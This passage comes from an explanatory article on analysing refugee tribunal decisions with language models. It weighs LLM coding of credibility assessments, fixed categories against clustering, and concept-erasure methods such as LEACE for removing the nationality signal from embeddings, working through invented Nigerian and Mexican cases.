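Coding errors could also differ by nationality, since names alone can change the labels that language models assign. The reported error rates combine all countries. A country that accounts for 3% of decisions would contribute only about 18 to the sample of 600, and a single error would move its rate by more than five percentage points. To check for this, the analyst should draw a separate sample from each of the main countries and have reviewers code it without seeing the model's answers.

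### Can models code the tribunal's reasons?

Whether a claim was late is mostly a question of fact. Comparing countries within a legal issue is harder because it requires identifying why the tribunal decided as it did. Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, tested part of this task, which was to determine whether the Danish Refugee Appeals Board had assessed an applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it believed the applicant.

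One summary in their data concerns a young Somali woman who had grown up in Yemen. The Board accepted that she had never been to Somalia, did not speak the language and had no family there, and it granted her protection. Although the summary does not include a statement that she was credible, the experts coded it as a positive credibility assessment, with only medium confidence that it contained an assessment. The same facts about Somalia also helped show that she would be in danger there, so a list of credibility words would have been little use.

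Two refugee law experts used 73 summaries to write a codebook with definitions and rules, then independently coded another 200 and agreed on 196. About 37% agreement was expected by chance, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or 0.97. The task was easier than highlighting every relevant word, but the result shows that experts can agree very closely once they settle on a precise question.

The team tried 21 language models with 30 prompts each, then tested the five best models on the 200 summaries, using three prompts for each model. Their macro F1 ranged from 84.4% to 94.7%, compared with 53% for guessing credibility from the outcome. A majority vote of the 15 model-prompt combinations was right in 96% of cases. Most of its eight errors confused belief with disbelief, which could seriously distort a comparison of how tribunals treat different nationalities. However, the expert who reviewed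 the errors considered only two unacceptable.

Careful prompt selection was essential, since one model's F1 score varied by more than 54 points between prompts in the preliminary tests. Disagreement between models can help an analyst decide which cases to send to an expert, but it won't catch every error. All 15 combinations gave the correct answer for 144 of the 200 summaries, so an expert might need to read up to 56 others. All 15 got one summary wrong, though the expert later found the models' majority answer acceptable and reconsidered the original label.

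Other kinds of reasoning may be harder to code. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants classified the arguments in 50 legal submissions written by language models. Their kappas for argument type ranged from 0.42 to 0.49, and they agreed on the number of arguments in only one submission, because one of them divided the text more finely. Coders of refugee decisions would have the same difficulty. If a tribunal disbelieves the student and adds that he could live safely in Abuja anyway, the codebook has to specify whether relocation counts as a second reason.

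### What fixed categories gain and lose

Coding lets the analyst choose which kind of similarity matters, whereas in clustering this depends on the embedding. A code for relocation groups the trader's decision with the shopkeeper's, even though one mentions Lagos and the other Mérida. The city names can still lead the model to apply the code incorrectly, but anyone can compare its answers with the text and count the mistakes. Clusters can't be checked this way because they have no stated meaning.

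Coding could also show whether Barale and colleagues' two Canadian clusters mainly separated immigration appeals from refugee claims. Rehaag's screening question excluded 3,610 of 11,181 Federal Court decisions because they did not review a refugee determination. A similar question would show how many AsyLex documents are immigration appeals.

The drawback is that the analyst finds only what the categories cover. The Danish topic model drew attention to Somali cases that the authorities had reopened after conditions changed. Under Rehaag's categories, most of these cases would probably have gone into "other grounds", along with claims about politics, religion and criminal gangs. A coding scheme for legal issues would also miss a paragraph that one judge pastes into every decision about a Nigerian claimant, unless someone had thought to check for repeated text.

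Analysts can recover some of that discovery by clustering one part of a collection, reading decisions from each cluster, and turning what they find into a codebook for the rest. A language model could suggest the categories, but they might reflect the same country pattern. If it proposed "claims involving al-Shabaab" as a legal issue, nearly every claimant in that category would be Somali, leaving hardly any from other countries for comparison. A category such as "fear of an armed group that controls territory" would allow the comparison.

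## Can the nationality signal be removed without losing legal content?

An analyst can try to remove nationality from the embeddings and cluster what remains, rather than replace the clusters with fixed categories. This technique, called concept erasure, changes the embeddings so that a given class of classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. It works best when the attribute is unrelated to the content the analyst wants to keep. In refugee decisions, nationality and legal issue are often correlated, so removing one can distort the other.

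### Adversarial removal

One early approach was adversarial training, which the European Court of Human Rights study used against "represented" and similar words. Elazar and Goldberg tested it on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative and to keep an adversary from predicting the writer's race from the same vector. The race labels were estimated from the tweet's language and the writer's location. The two groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

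After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same vectors. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure had been 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information about race but far from all of it.

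A likely reason is that the adversary trains on vectors that keep changing, while the new classifier trains on fixed ones. Using larger adversaries or several at once removed more of the signal, but never all of it. The attribute is also easier to recover before any removal when it is associated with the task. In data where race and sentiment were associated, a classifier could initially recover race 73.5% of the time.

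### How LEACE works

A later method, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), replaces the contest between networks with a formula. It looks for the smallest change to the embeddings *X* that leaves them uncorrelated with a labelled attribute *C*:

$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX + b - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{Cov}(PX + b,\, C) = 0$$

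The first part keeps the new vectors as close as possible to the old ones, on average. For nationality, *C* is a list with one entry per country, which is 1 for the claimant's country and 0 for the others. Zero covariance then means that the decisions from every country have the same average vector. The solution is

$$P = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XC})(W\Sigma_{XC})^{+}W, \qquad W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$$

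where Σ stands for a covariance matrix and the plus sign for a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inverse. *W* rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. The middle part picks out the directions linked to country, *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling, and *I* minus the result leaves everything else. The constant *b* keeps the overall average where it was. With two countries, LEACE removes a single direction, and with 50 it removes up to 49.

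Once the countries' average vectors are equal, no linear classifier can predict country from the vectors better than one that assigns every decision the same probabilities. This guarantee is exact for the decisions used to fit the formula but only approximate for new ones. It does not cover nonlinear classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), a related linear method cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the gender associated with a word from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it.

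After LEACE erases an attribute, small neural networks can still recover it much better than linear classifiers can. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs and tried to recover the erased attributes. On new photographs, linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the embedding model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

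K-means is not a linear classifier either. Two countries' decisions can have the same average vector and still fall into different clusters, for example if one country's decisions are close to the average and the other's form two groups on either side of it.

### Results with source and language

The best evidence that erasure can improve clusters comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested LEACE with ten embedding models. They combined policy texts from different sources, erased the source and ran k-means with 21 clusters, one for each policy category. Purity, the extent to which each cluster contains a single category, rose for every model and every combination of sources:

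| Sources combined | Purity before, ten models | Purity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.37 to 0.55 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Bills and executive orders | 0.32 to 0.46 | 0.37 to 0.51 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| All three | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.09 to 0.16 |

Even so, the best score after erasure was only 0.55, so source was far from the only reason the clusters didn't match the categories.

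The gains were larger for summaries of Swiss court decisions. The task was to use the German summary of a decision to find the French one, or the reverse. With the multilingual model E5-base, the right summary came first 17.8% of the time before the team erased language information from the vectors and 74.8% afterwards. A small model, MiniLM, improved only from 0.8% to 3.0%. Erasure can only uncover content that the vectors already contain.

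Fan and colleagues also checked for damage by applying their erasers to unrelated benchmarks, using MiniLM and E5-base-v2, a relative of E5-base. On five legal and three news search tasks, no score fell by more than 0.01. This suggests that erasure does little harm to content unrelated to the erased attribute, but it is weak evidence about content that correlates with the attribute in the original collection.

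The experiments erased source and language, not nationality. The Swiss test was especially favourable because each decision had a summary in both languages. If Nigerian and Mexican claimants brought identical cases, erasing nationality should work just as well.

### When country and legal issue go together

The 1,000 invented decisions used earlier to compare countries within each issue show what happens when they don't. The legal issue *z* is 1 for relocation and −1 for credibility, and the country *c* is 1 for Nigeria (country A) and −1 for Mexico (country B). Because 80% of the Nigerian decisions concern relocation and 80% of the Mexican ones concern credibility, *z* and *c* have a correlation of 0.6.

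Suppose the embedding is simply (*z*, *c*), with law on one axis and nationality on the other. It might seem that LEACE could delete the second number and leave the first alone. But *z* averages 0.6 for Nigerian decisions and −0.6 for Mexican ones, so it predicts country too. LEACE therefore also subtracts the part of *z* that country predicts:

$$(z,\ c) \;\longrightarrow\; (z - 0.6c,\ 0)$$

| Decision | Number | Before | After |
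|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, relocation (the trader) | 400 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Nigerian, credibility (the student) | 100 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| Mexican, relocation (the shopkeeper) | 100 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Mexican, credibility (the baker) | 400 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

Both countries now average 0, as the constraint requires. Erasure keeps 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, or 64%, of the variance of *z*, but it shrinks some contrasts and widens others. The typical cases from the two countries, the trader's and the baker's, were 2 apart on the issue axis and are now 0.8 apart, while the atypical ones, the student's and the shopkeeper's, were also 2 apart and are now 3.2 apart.

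K-means with two clusters can still separate the issues here, because all the relocation decisions are above zero and the credibility decisions are all below it. This would be a clear improvement if Nigeria and Mexico had been far apart in the original embedding, because the original clusters would then have grouped the decisions by country.

Real embeddings are noisier. If other wording adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the issue axis, a boundary at zero puts about 2% of the decisions on the wrong side before erasure and 17% after it. Nearly all the new errors are typical cases, because erasure has moved them close to the boundary.

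Erasure can make a search for similar cases worse even without noise. Before erasure, the trader's decision was at a distance of 2 from both the shopkeeper's and the student's, and 2.8 from the baker's. After erasure, the baker's decision was the closest of the three, although it shared neither the trader's country nor her legal issue.

The nationality signal also remains. Relocation decisions are at 0.4 for Nigeria and 1.6 for Mexico, so anyone who knows a decision's legal issue can infer the country from its value. K-means with four clusters would put the two countries' decisions in separate clusters.

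### Why a better formula would not solve this

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. In the example, suppose that relocation decisions had the same average vector *r* in both countries, and credibility decisions the same average *k*. The overall averages would then be 0.8*r* + 0.2*k* for Nigeria and 0.2*r* + 0.8*k* for Mexico, which differ by 0.6(*r* − *k*). LEACE makes that difference zero, so either *r* equals *k* and the averages no longer distinguish the legal issues, or the countries' averages still differ within at least one issue.

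The size of the distortion depends on how much the countries' caseloads differ. In the example, relocation cases make up 80% of one country's caseload and 20% of the other's. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the contrast between typical cases shrinks to 100% − 60% = 40% of its original size. If the shares were 45% and 35%, it would shrink only to 90%. An analyst can estimate these shares from a hand-coded sample before deciding whether to remove the nationality signal.

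*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a variant that also requires the embeddings to keep their covariance with a second set of labels, such as legal issues. In the example, this variant multiplies all four values by about 1.56. The atypical cases are still four times as far from zero as the typical ones, so k-means, which depends on relative distances, gives the same clusters.

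He et al. instead propose a method that removes the differences between groups within each task category and leaves the overall difference alone. In refugee decisions, this would mean erasing nationality differences within each legal issue. The example embedding becomes (*z*, 0.6*z*), which keeps the whole contrast between the issues. Someone could still guess the country correctly 80% of the time, but only by inferring it from the legal issue.

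Both methods were tested on hospital X-rays, where a collapsed lung stood in for the legal issue and a chest tube, which treats it, stood in for nationality. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

| Embeddings | AUC for collapsed lung, linear classifier | AUC for chest tube among images with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
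| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| Erasure within diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced diagnostic accuracy far more than erasing within categories did, and hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis. Much of the lost content remained in a less accessible form, since a small neural network recovered the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.918 originally. The advantage of erasing within categories mostly disappeared for weakly associated facial attributes. The study used images and binary attributes, so it does not show how well the method would work on text with dozens of countries.

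### Stronger erasure

Newer methods are designed to hide the attribute from nonlinear classifiers too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that the best earlier methods left race or gender predictable 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method brings this close to chance by gradually reducing a measure of nonlinear dependence, but its results worsen as the attribute and the task become more closely associated. One of their tests used an 80/20 split, the same as in the invented decisions.

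In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to produce a vector that is independent of the attribute, while a second network can rebuild the original from that vector and the attribute. On short biographies, their method reduced accuracy at guessing gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession, out of 28, about 74% of the time. With Obliviator, another erasure method, accuracy for profession was 56% to 61% at a similar level of erasure.

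Despite these impressive results, complete erasure would make clustering useless for finding the legal issue in the invented decisions. The product *zc* is 1 for decisions that are typical of their country and −1 for the others. It equals 1 for 80% of the decisions from each country, so it carries no information about nationality, and anyone who knows both *zc* and the country can work out the issue. It therefore meets both of Simai and colleagues' conditions for perfect erasure. But half of the decisions with each value of *zc* concern relocation, so clusters based on it would put the trader with the baker and have no connection with the legal issue.

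Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume the content worth keeping is independent of the attribute, and that when it isn't, no method can preserve all of the content and erase all of the attribute.

### Labels, small countries and unknown confounders

The analyst needs each claimant's country to fit LEACE, but not to apply it to further decisions. In a large collection with two countries, random mistakes in these labels do little harm because they weaken the measured covariance without changing its direction, so LEACE removes the same direction. Systematic mistakes do more harm. If software labels Nigerians as Ghanaian whenever they once worked in Accra, LEACE will partly remove wording about Accra instead of nationality.

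Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, offer a method that needs only the overall share of each country. It alternates between guessing each decision's country and finding the directions to remove. They warn that it can damage the main task when the attribute and the task labels have similar proportions. Half of the invented decisions are Nigerian and half concern relocation, so the method could easily confuse the two and erase the legal issue.

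Subtracting each country's average vector from its decisions also makes the averages equal, but it can add nationality to vectors that did not contain it. Suppose the embedding consists only of the legal issue *z*. Subtracting the country averages turns it into *z* − 0.6*c*, which has a different value for every combination of country and issue. LEACE would delete *z* altogether, which harms the legal analysis but does not reveal nationality. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives a similar warning about a version that uses each document's own label. In the X-ray study, a method that subtracts the overall difference between groups made the chest tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than in the original embeddings.

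Countries with few decisions can lose legal content even when every label is correct, because LEACE gives every country the same average. If a collection has only one decision from Bhutan, that decision is its country's average, so erasure moves it to the centre of the whole collection and removes everything distinctive about it. Two Bhutanese decisions would end up on exactly opposite sides of the centre, whatever they were about. Fan and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem with news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a few articles each. Erasing the source did not improve their results. They suggest merging similar sources, but merging Nigeria with Ghana would leave the differences between the two in place.

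Erasing nationality also leaves in place any confounders that nobody recorded, such as the interpreter's phrasing. If the collection records the judge, the analyst can erase that too, but this may remove more legal content when judges specialise. Removing the direction in which the embeddings vary most needs no labels, and it sometimes helped Fan and colleagues match summaries of US Supreme Court cases. But it sharply reduced performance on their outside benchmarks, where LEACE had done no harm.

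### Erasure, masking or separate clusters?

The alternatives to erasure fail in different ways:

| Method | What the analyst needs | Legal content at risk | Nationality signal that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | A list of words | Whatever the masked words expressed | Phrasing, typical stories and words missing from the list |
| LEACE | Claimants' countries | Anything correlated with country | Differences within an issue and nonlinear traces |
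| Erasure within issues | Countries and legal issues for a sample | Real differences between countries within an issue | Differences in the mix of issues, and nonlinear traces |
| Clustering each country separately | Countries, and many decisions from each | None removed, but the clusters don't match across countries | Differences in region or ethnicity within a country |

Masking lets anyone read the altered text and see what is missing. If country names alone produced the second number in the invented embedding, masking them would leave *z* unchanged, which is better than LEACE achieves. LEACE is more useful against clues that are hard to list, such as an interpreter's favourite phrases, but it can't distinguish those phrases from a legal issue that is equally common in one country's cases.

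Clustering each country separately avoids the distortion altogether, since nationality does not vary within a group. The distance between the trader and the student stays at 2. But cluster 1 for Nigeria need not correspond to cluster 1 for Mexico, so someone has to match the clusters by reading decisions from each. Separate clustering is also no use for a country with only a dozen decisions.

Erasing nationality within legal issues requires labels for the issues the analyst hoped to discover, although it otherwise looks like the best option. It makes most sense when experts can label a few thousand decisions and the analyst wants to apply the result to tens of thousands more. The analyst also needs enough examples of each combination of country and issue. In the X-ray study, the rarest combination had only about 100 examples for fitting, and the protection for that combination was only approximate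 on new images.

### Comparing clusters before and after

Fan and colleagues recommend applying linear erasure before analyzing any texts from several sources or languages. This is sensible when the source is irrelevant to the question. For refugee decisions, it is safer to run the analysis both with and without erasure and treat the difference as evidence about the embeddings.

The analyst should fit LEACE on part of the collection, apply it to the remaining decisions, and cluster those decisions as they were before and after LEACE. As a control, the analyst should also fit LEACE with shuffled country labels. This removes about as many directions, so it shows how much the clusters change when the removed directions have no real connection with nationality.

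The two most important measurements are the gap between countries within each legal issue and how well the clusters match issues that experts have coded by hand. If, for example, erasure cuts the gap among relocation decisions from 36 percentage points to 4 and raises the match with the coded issues from 61% to 75%, country wording was probably obscuring the legal pattern, much as language did in the Swiss summaries. If the gap narrows but the match falls from 75% to 61%, erasure has probably removed legal content too, and the cleaned clusters are a worse guide to the law than the originals. If neither changes, the original clusters did not depend much on the average differences between countries, though they could still reflect nationality in ways that LEACE does not remove.

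Reading the decisions that changed cluster helps to separate these cases. In the invented collection with noise, erasure misplaced almost only Nigerian relocation cases and Mexican credibility cases, the most common type from each country. A similar pattern in real decisions would suggest that erasure had reduced a genuine legal difference.
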